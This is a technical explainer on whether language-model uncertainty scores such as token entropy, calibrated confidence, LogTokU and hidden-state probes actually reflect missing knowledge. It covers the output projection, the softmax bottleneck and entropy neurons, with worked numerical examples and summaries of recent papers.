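# Do uncertainty estimates from language-model outputs track what the model does not know?

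## What it would mean for an uncertainty score to track a knowledge gap

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which it does by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Uncertainty quantification turns those probabilities, or other signals from the model, into a score that indicates how far to trust an answer. As Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, models tend to state falsehoods in the same confident phrasing as truths, so the wording of an answer gives a reader little warning. A good score would let a system decline to answer, ask for clarification or hand the question to a person.

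Many of these uses assume that the score rises when the model lacks a relevant fact. This is harder to test than it looks, partly because a score can be good in ways that have little to do with missing facts.

### From hidden state to token

Given the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" (the answer is Sweden), the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on the positions before it. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the output projection converts the hidden state at the final position into the token distribution, the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The projection normalises the hidden state, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a raw score (a logit) for each vocabulary token,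 and applies the softmax function, which makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. With sampling, the same prompt can therefore yield different answers. The model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35.

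An uncertainty method can take its reading at several points along this path. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish methods that read the updates written by individual components, the hidden state, the token distribution, or the meanings of finished answers. The token distribution is the usual baseline, and the simplest way to summarise it is its Shannon entropy, or token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

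$$H = -\sum_{t \in V} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. The logarithms are base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. For the Vänern prompt, Ahdritz and colleagues imagine a model that gives "Sweden" 0.4, "Norway" 0.4 and "Europe" 0.2. The entropy is then 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.52 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three tokens. If the model instead put 0.9 on "Sweden" and 0.05 on each of the others, the entropy would fall to 0.57 bits, and it would be zero if one token had all the probability.

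Entropy describes the whole distribution, whereas confidence applies to a particular answer. Researchers often use the words as opposites, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. For example, sampling from the sharper of the two Vänern distributions produces "Norway" one time in twenty. When that happens, the entropy is still a low 0.57 bits, but the model's confidence in the token it produced is 0.05, so a confidence threshold would catch the mistake and an entropy threshold would miss it.

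### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model may spread its probability across several tokens for different reasons, and a single token distribution does not show which reason applies. Aleatoric uncertainty is the standard term for uncertainty that remains even for a perfect model, because several continuations or answers are possible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. A fair coin is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes that no amount of extra training data would improve on a prediction of 50% heads.

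A model may give a word low probability because it lacks knowledge or because many other words would fit. In a post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ahdritz and colleagues take the sentence "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and suppose that the model gave "lakes" a probability of 5%. This does not mean the model is only 5% confident that Sweden's lakes are beautiful, because the other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" or "people", all of which are compatible with beautiful lakes. If the model instead writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland", again with 5% on the last word, only one country is correct, so the low probability is a good reason to suspect that the model has made something up.

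The figure is 5% both times because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a text, and the probability directly estimates only that. It becomes something like a belief about the world only where the text allows a single true continuation. Many prompts restrict the continuation less tightly. "Vänern is" could continue in dozens of natural ways, and a model that has stored nothing about Vänern would spread its probability partly for that reason and partly because it lacks the knowledge.

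The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the setting. Uncertainty about a coin toss looks aleatoric, but measuring the coin's position and speed reduces it, which shows that part of it was epistemic. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, use this example to argue that the division makes sense only within a stated model of the situation. They count uncertainty as epistemic if an available step, such as asking the user a clarifying question, could reduce it. Liu and colleagues instead classify the uncertainty from an unclear prompt, such as "What is the capital of this country?", as aleatoric, because even a perfect model could not resolve it. Their narrower use of "epistemic" is more helpful for studying knowledge gaps, since uncertainty about which country the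 user means does not indicate a missing fact about capitals.

A knowledge gap is a fact that the model has not stored or cannot retrieve. Ideally, a gap would produce epistemic uncertainty in the model's probabilities, but it may not. A model may have learned something false and give it a high probability, so its distribution is narrow even though the true fact is missing.

### Calibration, error detection and the missing fact

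Someone who says that an uncertainty score "works" may mean that it corresponds to how often the model is right (calibration), that it ranks wrong answers above right ones (error detection), or that it is high because the model lacks a fact (tracking a knowledge gap). Researchers often conflate these claims, and evidence for one can look like evidence for another.

Calibration is a property of confidences. If a model assigns confidence $c$ to a set of answers, a share $c$ of them should be right:

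$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If a model is calibrated on multiple-choice questions, option A is right in about 30% of the cases where the model gives it a 30% probability. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

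Error detection depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the answers. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 600 right, and reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its calibration error is zero, because its average confidence equals the share of right answers. Its AUROC is 0.5, because all 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and each tie counts as half. The curve gives the same result. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines it by sweeping a threshold and recording the shares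 of right and wrong answers that pass. Here every threshold passes either all the answers or none, so the curve is a straight diagonal with half the square underneath. A score can therefore be perfectly calibrated and contain no information about which answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of the confidence that models state in words, reports AUROC alongside calibration error for this reason.

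A score can also rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If the score is 0.99 for each of the 600 right answers and 0.98 for each of the 400 wrong ones, the ranking is perfect and the AUROC is 1. But none of the answers scored 0.98 are right, and the calibration error, with one bin for each value, is about 0.40. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, since models' self-reported confidences are often off in absolute terms but may still put the answers in a useful order.

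Calibration also depends on the set of questions. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) accordingly defines it over a population. If the 1,000 questions consist of 500 on geography, with 450 right, and 500 on medicine, with 150 right, the constant 0.6 is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is 30 points too low for geography and 30 points too high for medicine, so the overall calibration doesn't help a user who asks only medical questions.

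Neither measure refers to knowledge, so a score can detect errors without tracking a knowledge gap. Suppose 250 of the model's 400 wrong answers come from missing facts and 150 from misreading the question. A score that is high for the 150 misreadings and has one constant low value for everything else would reach an AUROC of 0.69, because 150 wrong answers score higher than every right one and the other 250 tie with them. That is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, even though the score responds to none of the missing facts. A score that does respond to them can also be rated lower for doing so. A blind guess on a four-option question is right one time in four, and a score that correctly registers the gap behind a lucky guess is marked down because the answer was right.

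The difference between being wrong and lacking the fact appears in practice. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests a model on several variants of the same question. It calls an error a semantic illusion if at least one variant corrects it, and a confabulation if no tested variant produces the right answer. In a semantic illusion, it is hard to describe the fact as absent, since the model could evidently produce the answer. Confabulations are better candidates for knowledge gaps, but an untested variant might still have worked. The paper treats both labels as relative to the set of variants tried, not as fixed properties of the model.

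### Substitutes for a missing label

The claim that a score tracks a knowledge gap is the hardest of these claims to test. An evaluator can check a model's output against a reference answer, but there is no reference list of the facts stored in the model's parameters and no agreed value for how uncertain it should have been. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the judge problem and ask how anyone would verify that a reported 80% reflects a real state of uncertainty rather than an artefact of the calculation. An ideal experiment might compare two copies of a model that differ in a single stored fact and see whether the score changes, but studies mostly use tests that are easier to run.

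Studies most often use wrong answers as a substitute for knowledge gaps. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 evaluate uncertainty scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only how well the scores rank answers. Correctness labels don't separate errors caused by missing facts from other errors. They also depend on how answers are marked. An exact-match rule rejects "10 cents" when the reference answer is "$0.10", while a rule based on meaning accepts it. Chen and colleagues add that for open-ended answers, changing the threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which uncertainty method performs best.

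Invented entities avoid the problem of hidden knowledge, since a model cannot have stored facts about something that does not exist. *HalluLens* (2025) mixes parts of real names to make new animals, plants and medicines (one prompt asks about the animal "Penapis lusitanica") and has language models invent businesses, events and products. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities from real concepts in many fields. However, an uncertainty score could rise for strange names without rising in the more ordinary case where a model has forgotten a fact about something real, such as a company's founding date.

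Asking about events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, keeps the questions about the real world. But it is hard to find events that nobody could have inferred beforehand. *LLMLagBench* (2025) excludes questions about scheduled events and questions that general knowledge would answer, but notes that some guessable ones may remain. If the test is whether the model declines to answer, the result also reflects its post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers apply after next-token pretraining. Two models with the same gap may respond differently because their developers rewarded different behavior.

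A larger model can serve as a proxy for what was knowable. Ahdritz and colleagues run the same text through a small model and a much larger one. Where the small model is uncertain and the large one is confident, they label the small model's uncertainty epistemic. The method works on running text, without questions or answer keys, but it mislabels uncertainty about facts that both models lack. The text must also be new to both models, because the large one may otherwise be confident only because it has memorised the passage. For one family of models, Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used Wikipedia articles created after the training cutoff.

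The remaining substitute is to count how often an entity or a fact appears in the training data and assume that the model probably doesn't know the rare ones. This requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. Frequency is also an unreliable measure of what the model retained, since it may retain a fact that appeared twice but not one that appeared fifty times.

The choice of substitute matters most for probes, because a probe learns to predict whatever its labels mark. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on hidden states or other model signals to predict a property such as correctness. A probe trained on wrong answers learns to detect wrong answers, including those that come from misread questions, while one trained on invented names may learn to detect odd names.

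## What the output projection keeps and discards

As a formula, the output projection is

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the token distribution, $h$ is the last hidden state, a list of $D$ numbers, and $\operatorname{norm}$ is the normalisation. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row of $D$ numbers for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. $V$ is usually much larger than $D$. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and an estimated hidden state of about 4,600 numbers. The projection therefore turns $h$ into a list more than twenty times as long, which is long enough to hold all the information in $h$. Some of that information is still lost, and the formula shows which part.

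### A small projection by hand

Normalisation comes in two common versions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) lists RMSNorm for the Llama and Qwen models and LayerNorm for Pythia, a family of open models built for research. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma_i$:

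$$\operatorname{norm}(h)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

The weights are the same for every input, so one can fold them into $W_U$ and ignore them. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes no practical difference here. Doubling every coordinate of $h$ also doubles the root mean square, so the result stays the same. RMSNorm therefore removes the length of $h$ and keeps its direction. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it also removes any constant added to all of them.

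Suppose a model has two hidden coordinates, RMSNorm weights all equal to one, and three tokens, A, B and C, whose rows in $W_U$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). RMSNorm divides the hidden state (3, 4) by its root mean square, √12.5 or about 3.54, which gives (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying by $W_U$ gives logits of 0.85, 1.13 and −1.98. Softmax exponentiates these to 2.34, 3.10 and 0.14, then divides each by their sum.

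| Hidden state | Normalised state | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.85, 1.13, −1.98 | 0.42, 0.56, 0.02 | 0.78 nats |
| (6, 8) | (0.85, 1.13) | 0.85, 1.13, −1.98 | 0.42, 0.56, 0.02 | 0.78 nats |
| (4, 3) | (1.13, 0.85) | 1.13, 0.85, −1.98 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.02 | 0.78 nats |

(Nats are the units of entropy with natural logarithms; 0.78 nats is 1.13 bits.)

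The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) differ only in length, so the projection gives them the same distribution. The state (4, 3) favors A instead of B. Its distribution shows this, but its entropy is the same because entropy ignores which token has which probability. If A is the right answer, entropy cannot distinguish the state that favors it from the two that favor B.

A single sampled token provides little more information. The state (3, 4) produces B 56% of the time, and (4, 3) produces it 42% of the time. Someone guessing from one token which of the two states produced it would be right about 57% of the time, against 50% for a blind guess. In this example, most of the information loss happens after the projection, when a method reduces the distribution to one number or a decoding rule picks one token.

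The small example also exaggerates how much normalisation removes. With two coordinates, fixing the length removes half of what can vary, but in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, RMSNorm leaves 4,095 that can vary independently and LayerNorm leaves 4,094. The missing length could conceivably carry information about uncertainty, but only as a by-product, because training does not directly push the model to store any there. Only the projection uses the last hidden state, and the training loss depends only on the output probabilities.

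### Running the projection backwards

Softmax also discards any constant added to every logit, because adding it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Logits of 10.85, 11.13 and 8.02 would give the same probabilities as the logits in the table's first row.

Whether any other information is lost depends on $W_U$. The full token distribution determines the normalised state exactly if $W_U$ meets two conditions. It must have full column rank, so that any change to the state changes at least one logit. There must also be no change to the state that raises all the logits equally, because softmax would give the same probabilities.

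The example meets both conditions, so one can work backwards from its probabilities. For the state (3, 4), the logarithm of A's probability divided by C's is 2.83, and the same calculation for B and C gives 3.11. These are differences between logits, in which any common constant has cancelled. Writing the normalised state as $(u_1, u_2)$, the rows of $W_U$ give

$$2u_1 + u_2 = 2.83, \qquad u_1 + 2u_2 = 3.11$$

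and the solution is (0.85, 1.13). The probabilities and the matrix together reveal the direction of the hidden state, though not whether it was (3, 4) or (6, 8).

Nazir and colleagues prove the general version. They choose one token as a reference, divide the probabilities of $D$ other tokens by its probability and take logarithms. The resulting $D$ numbers equal the vector that enters the unembedding, multiplied by a fixed $D \times D$ matrix. If that matrix is invertible, the numbers contain all the information in the vector, in different coordinates. Someone who knows the weights can undo the multiplication to recover the vector itself.

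In practice, Nazir and colleagues got better results with $D + 100$ random tokens than with the first $D$ in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first $D$ have almost linearly dependent rows. They tested whether the compressed version had lost anything useful by training a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from it. With one generation step, the model recovered 24.3% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, while an older method that used the probabilities of the whole vocabulary recovered 17.0%. For the base version of Llama 2, the rates were nearly equal, at 27.0% and 26.6%. These results are good indirect evidence that about $D$ probabilities are enough, but they don't measure the rank of $W_U$, which Liang and colleagues note is often assumed to be full.

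Full rank is also a weak guarantee, because a full-rank matrix can still barely respond to changes in some directions. A singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions in the normalised state and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales a change in that direction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* applies this decomposition after subtracting the average row from $W_U$, which removes the part of each logit that all tokens share. In an RMSNorm model, the two conditions for inversion then reduce to the single condition that no singular value is zero.

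If the smallest singular value is 0.001, moving the normalised state by one unit in the corresponding direction changes each logit by at most 0.001, and so each probability by at most about 0.2% of its value. One could recover the movement from exact probabilities, but not from probabilities rounded to two decimals or from the few that a commercial interface returns. Some neurons still adjust the model's confidence through such weakly read directions.

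### When a later stage is enough

Whether any of these losses matters depends on what someone wants to find out. Liang and colleagues divide the computation into four stages and show that each stage determines the next. The component updates add up to the hidden state, the output projection turns the hidden state into a token distribution, and grouping possible answers by meaning turns the probabilities of whole answers into a distribution over meanings.

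Each step merges things that were distinct. Updates of (1, 4) and (2, 0) add up to (3, 4), and so do updates of (10, 4) and (−7, 0). In the second case, two components pushed the first coordinate in opposite directions, which might be a sign of conflict inside the model, but the hidden state contains only the sum. Later, grouping by meaning treats "Sweden" and "It is in Sweden" as one answer, although they are different strings of tokens with different probabilities.

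Liang and colleagues then give a condition for recovering a target, meaning any property that an uncertainty score is supposed to reveal. A method that reads only a later stage can recover the target if the target is a function of what that stage contains. It cannot if two earlier states look identical at that stage but have different values of the target. In the three-token example, the token distribution shows whether A is more likely than B. Entropy does not, since (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same entropy but A is more likely than B in only one of them. The length of the hidden state cannot be recovered from either the token distribution or its entropy.

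The same test applies to knowledge gaps. If two prompts produce exactly the same token distribution, but the model has stored the relevant fact for only one of them, no score computed from that distribution can separate them. Exact matches across a whole vocabulary are presumably rare, but prompts with nearly the same entropy are easy to find. For example, an even split between "Sweden" and "Norway" has the same entropy as an even split between "lakes" and "landscapes", though only the first suggests that the model lacks a fact. Entropy therefore fails this test in many more cases than the full distribution does.

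These results concern information that is present, which Liang and colleagues distinguish from information that an estimator can use. Presence is a very weak requirement. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) cites a proof by other researchers that, in the standard kind of language model, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, and that training never makes two of them coincide. The hidden state therefore identifies the whole prompt. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the answer, and so determines whether the answer is right. For any such model and any set of questions, there must then be a rule that correctly maps each hidden state to "right" or "wrong".

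But that rule could be a lookup table that can only be filled in with the answer key, so its existence isn't evidence that the model represents its own ignorance. A more informative test is whether a simple estimator, such as a linear probe, can learn the distinction from some questions and apply it to new ones.

How much information an estimator can use depends on the estimator and on the form of the information. In the three-token example, a linear formula can recover the normalised state from the log-ratios of the probabilities but not from the probabilities themselves. On Llama 2 Chat, the inverter did better with the compressed numbers than with the full set of probabilities from which they can be computed. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the compressed form may make the same information easier for the inverter to use.

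Usable information therefore need not shrink at every step, even though the information present never grows. Liang and colleagues expect usable information to shrink as a rule, and in their experiment the earlier stages predicted correctness slightly better in most cases. But an estimator that reads an earlier stage also has to learn to ignore everything irrelevant to the target. A probe on hidden states usually needs labelled examples, whereas a method that works with meanings usually needs several sampled answers to each question.

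### Raw logits as a measure of evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that softmax discards information about how much evidence a model's probabilities are based on. They imagine one model that saw a question three times in training, with three different answers, and another that saw it 3,000 times with the same three answers. Both may give each answer a probability of one third, even though the second model had a thousand times as much evidence. Ma and colleagues claim that the raw logits preserve this difference, because suitable tokens accumulate larger logits as training continues.

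They also give two real questions as an example. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the most likely first token of a name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would be correct. The model answered a question about the future of the universe very confidently, which they attribute to it knowing only one hypothesis. A score based on probability would rate the answer about the universe as more reliable.

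Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ and treats them as amounts of evidence. In statistical terms, they are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. LogTokU computes an aleatoric score from how evenly the evidence is spread, and an epistemic score from how much there is:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k + 1)}$$

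Large logits make this score small. A model with several large logits counts as having several good answers, while a model with only small logits counts as lacking knowledge.

The thought experiment is sound, because a probability alone doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. But the formula works only if the level of the logits measures evidence. Cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss, doesn't train the level to do this, because it depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits of [20, 18] and [30, 28] both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Yet with $K = 2$, their epistemic score is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second.

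They reply that the loss indirectly constrains the level of the logits. They rewrite cross-entropy as the sum of a loss from evidential deep learning, a method that does train its outputs to represent evidence, and a remainder that they interpret as a penalty on the size of the logits. The algebra is right, but rewriting a loss cannot add a penalty to it. If the correct token has the larger logit, the loss is 0.127 for both [20, 18] and [30, 28]. Moving from the first pair to the second raises the evidential part from 0.644 to 0.660 and lowers the supposed penalty by the same amount, from −0.517 to −0.533, even though the logits are larger.

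The epistemic score can also change without any change in the model's behavior. In the three-token example, adding (5, 5) to every row of $W_U$ raises all three logits by 9.90 for the state (3, 4). The probabilities stay the same, as they do for every other state, but the epistemic score computed from the top two logits falls from 0.50 to 0.08. The two versions of the model would produce the same text and have the same loss on any data, yet LogTokU would rate one as far better informed.

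Softmax erases the level of an arbitrary list of logits, but a model's logits are not arbitrary, and their level can be recovered where the conditions for inversion hold. The probabilities and $W_U$ then determine the normalised state, and multiplying that state by $W_U$ gives the raw logits, including their level. In the original example, the three logits always sum to zero, so only one level is possible for any set of probabilities. Reading the raw logits may still be more convenient, and their level could correlate with familiarity in a particular trained model, for instance because of how training started or how it limited the size of the weights. Any such correlation would have to be tested in each model.

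LogTokU did do well in Ma and colleagues' own tests on six Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.80. This was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than token entropy, the best alternative on every model. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how their meanings vary, reached only 0.49 to 0.63. In another test, models labelled the emotions in tweets and used the epistemic score to decide whether to add a second label, which gained a point if right and risked losing one if wrong. LogTokU had the highest normalised score on all six models. It scored 86.2% against 74.9% for entropy on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 83.9% against 82.3% on the smallest Llama 3.

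The improvement is hard to attribute to evidence strength, because LogTokU differs from entropy in several ways. It uses only the largest logits, combines them with a different formula, and rates an answer by its least reliable tokens. A better control would subtract a constant from each set of logits to give them all the same average, then recompute the score. If most of the advantage survived, the level of the logits would not be the cause. In addition, the TruthfulQA test measures error detection, which is different from tracking what the model does not know. For example, Ma and colleagues count an answer as reliable when the evidence is weak but favors one token, a case they describe as lacking knowledge but knowing what to suggest.

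### Distributions that a narrow hidden state cannot express

The token distribution loses information from the hidden state, but it is also limited by it. A hidden state of $D$ numbers cannot produce every possible distribution over $V$ tokens, a limit researchers call the softmax bottleneck. If we stack the logits for many contexts into a table, with one row per context and one column per token, the table has rank at most $D$, however many contexts there are.

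In an extreme case, the vector entering the unembedding might be a single number $x$ that can take any value, with weights of 1, 0 and −1 for tokens A, B and C. Their logits are then $x$, 0 and $-x$. B can never be the most likely token, and no value of $x$ splits the probability between A and C while leaving almost none for B. If the training text had such a split, the model would have to output a different distribution, and its entropy would be wrong for reasons unrelated to what the model had learned.

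With a hidden state of width two, one can space the tokens' rows in the output projection evenly around a circle. A hidden state that points towards a token's row gives that token the largest logit, and scaling up the rows brings its probability as close to one as desired. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A model can therefore express the right confidence in its most likely token despite the bottleneck, but the bottleneck restricts how the remaining probability is spread, which affects entropy.

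The restriction depends on how many continuations are plausible. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) studies targets that split probability equally among $k$ tokens. It proves that a width of $2k$ is enough to represent all such targets if the rest of the network can supply the ideal hidden state for each. For $k = 1$ this gives a width of two, in line with Godey and Artzi's result. A model with 4,096 hidden dimensions could in principle represent 2,048 equally likely continuations. If the network supplies only approximately ideal states, the required width grows by a factor of about $\log(V/k)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. This factor is roughly 7 for 100 continuations and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

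*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tests the bottleneck against real text. It counts how often each token follows a given string of tokens in the training data. A model with unlimited flexibility would converge to these frequencies, because they minimise the training loss. The paper then compares them with the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The match is almost perfect on about a fifth of the sampled strings, but there is a long tail where model and data differ widely.

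Yang and colleagues, who described the softmax bottleneck in 2018, suspected that natural text was too complex for a low-rank table of logits to represent. If so, the bottleneck might account for the tail. Izzo tested this by removing the network and keeping only the bottleneck. He gave each of roughly 84,000 strings its own freely adjustable vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and fitted these vectors together with an unembedding matrix. The result matched the frequencies in the data far more closely than even the largest trained model did. So on this sample, the width of the hidden state did not prevent the trained models from matching the data. Izzo cautions that a model makes about 300 billion predictions in training and that a larger sample might not fit so well.

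If the models have room to express these distributions, part of the difficulty seems to be learning them. Zucchet and colleagues analyse a simplified model with only the unembedding and softmax. When the hidden states are random, the number of contexts this model can store is proportional to $DV/k$, so doubling the number of plausible continuations, $k$, halves the capacity. Early in training, the error on a target with $k$ continuations falls at a rate of $1/k$, because each correct token appears only a fraction of the time. Late in training, the remaining error is roughly proportional to $k$. Sampling noise adds further error, because training provides one sampled next token at a time rather than the full set of probabilities. This extra error is proportional to $(k-1)/k$, which is zero when only one continuation is possible. They call the combined effect the curse of ambiguity and report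 the same signs in language models trained on real text.

Izzo's comparison supports the same conclusion. He was surprised to find that the Pythia models do poorly on strings that are common in the training data but have many possible continuations. A shortage of examples can't explain this. Random variation between training runs can't explain all of the gap either, because separately trained copies of the larger models he tested were closer to each other than to the data.

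Godey and Artzi attribute the problem to how training corrects the model. After each prediction, training uses the loss to compute how each of the $V$ logits should change. This correction reaches the rest of the network through the unembedding matrix, which passes back only the part that fits into $D$ dimensions. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the lost part has 95–99% of the length of the full correction. The surviving part has 14–31% of that length, rather than 1–5%, because the two parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. This agrees with the cosine similarities they report between the correction before and after it passes through the matrix, which are mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

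Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same internal layers, but restricted the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster. Lowering the rank both worsens the corrections and limits the distributions a model can express, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects. Godey and Artzi therefore built an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A small model of width 576 can easily represent this language, yet training became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times on average.

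The artificial language also helps distinguish the two explanations for poor learning. After the first symbol, each text has exactly one correct continuation, so learning should be easy if the curse of ambiguity is the only obstacle. The failure at large vocabularies must have another cause, and lost corrections are a plausible one. Conversely, Zucchet and colleagues derive their slowdown for an output layer trained in isolation, where no correction passes back to earlier layers. Both problems could therefore affect the same model. The papers differ more over how much width matters. Zucchet and colleagues count limited width as one cause of the curse, but under their ideal threshold, a width of 2,560 would allow 1,280 equally likely continuations, which is consistent with Izzo's finding that this width was ample for his sample.

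Entropy is least dependable as an uncertainty score when it is high. Low entropy usually occurs in contexts with few plausible continuations, and those distributions are the easiest to learn. High entropy comes from a broad distribution, whose shape the model is more likely to have learned badly. If a model has stored nothing about when a company was founded, it should ideally spread its probability over a hundred or so plausible tokens. A hidden state of ordinary width can represent that distribution, but the model may not have learned to produce it accurately.

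## Neurons that change confidence without changing the answer

A few neurons in a model's last layer change how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens, but mostly don't change the ranking of the tokens by probability. An entropy score therefore depends on these neurons as well as on what the model knows about the question.

A neuron here is a unit in a layer's feed-forward block. It computes one number from the hidden state, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state. In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI, whose vectors were unusually long but had little direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training usually penalises large weights, so a long vector is probably useful. Gurnee and colleagues found the same neurons again and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations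 changed the output's entropy more than raising those of other neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) then worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

### A coordinate that the unembedding ignores

Entropy neurons write along directions to which the unembedding matrix gives almost no weight. We can see why this still affects the output by adding a third hidden coordinate, with a weight of zero for every token, to the earlier three-token model. The rows for A, B and C become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). In this example, an entropy neuron adds 10 to the third coordinate.

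| Hidden state | Root mean square | Logits for A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 2.89 | 1.04, 1.39, −2.42 | 0.41, 0.58, 0.01 | 0.74 nats |
| (3, 4, 10) | 6.45 | 0.46, 0.62, −1.08 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.09 | 0.93 nats |

(The first row differs slightly from the two-coordinate version because the mean now runs over three numbers.)

The unembedding gives the 10 no weight, but RMSNorm includes it in the root mean square, which grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24. All three logits shrink by that factor, which is equivalent to raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2.24. B is still the most likely token, but the distribution is flatter. If the third coordinate kept growing, the entropy would approach its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

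RMSNorm still normalizes the hidden state's overall length, but the neuron adds length in only one direction, which turns the hidden state away from the directions that the unembedding maps to logits.

The example also shows that different internal states can have the same entropy. The state (0.9, 1.2, 3) points in the same direction as (3, 4, 10), so it produces the same distribution. But the rest of the network has provided little support for any token in the first state and much more in the second, where the neuron has damped it.

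### Testing the mechanism

Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional hidden state to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions.

To measure how the neurons act, Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation $n$ at its average value $\bar n$. If $w$ is the neuron's output vector, the last hidden state changes from $h$ to

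$$h' = h + (\bar n - n)\,w$$

They recorded the average absolute change in the model's loss, which they call the total effect. Then they repeated the ablation with the normalisation's denominator frozen at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

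On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect of the six entropy neurons. It removed about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the mechanism in the example accounts for less than half of the effect in those two families.

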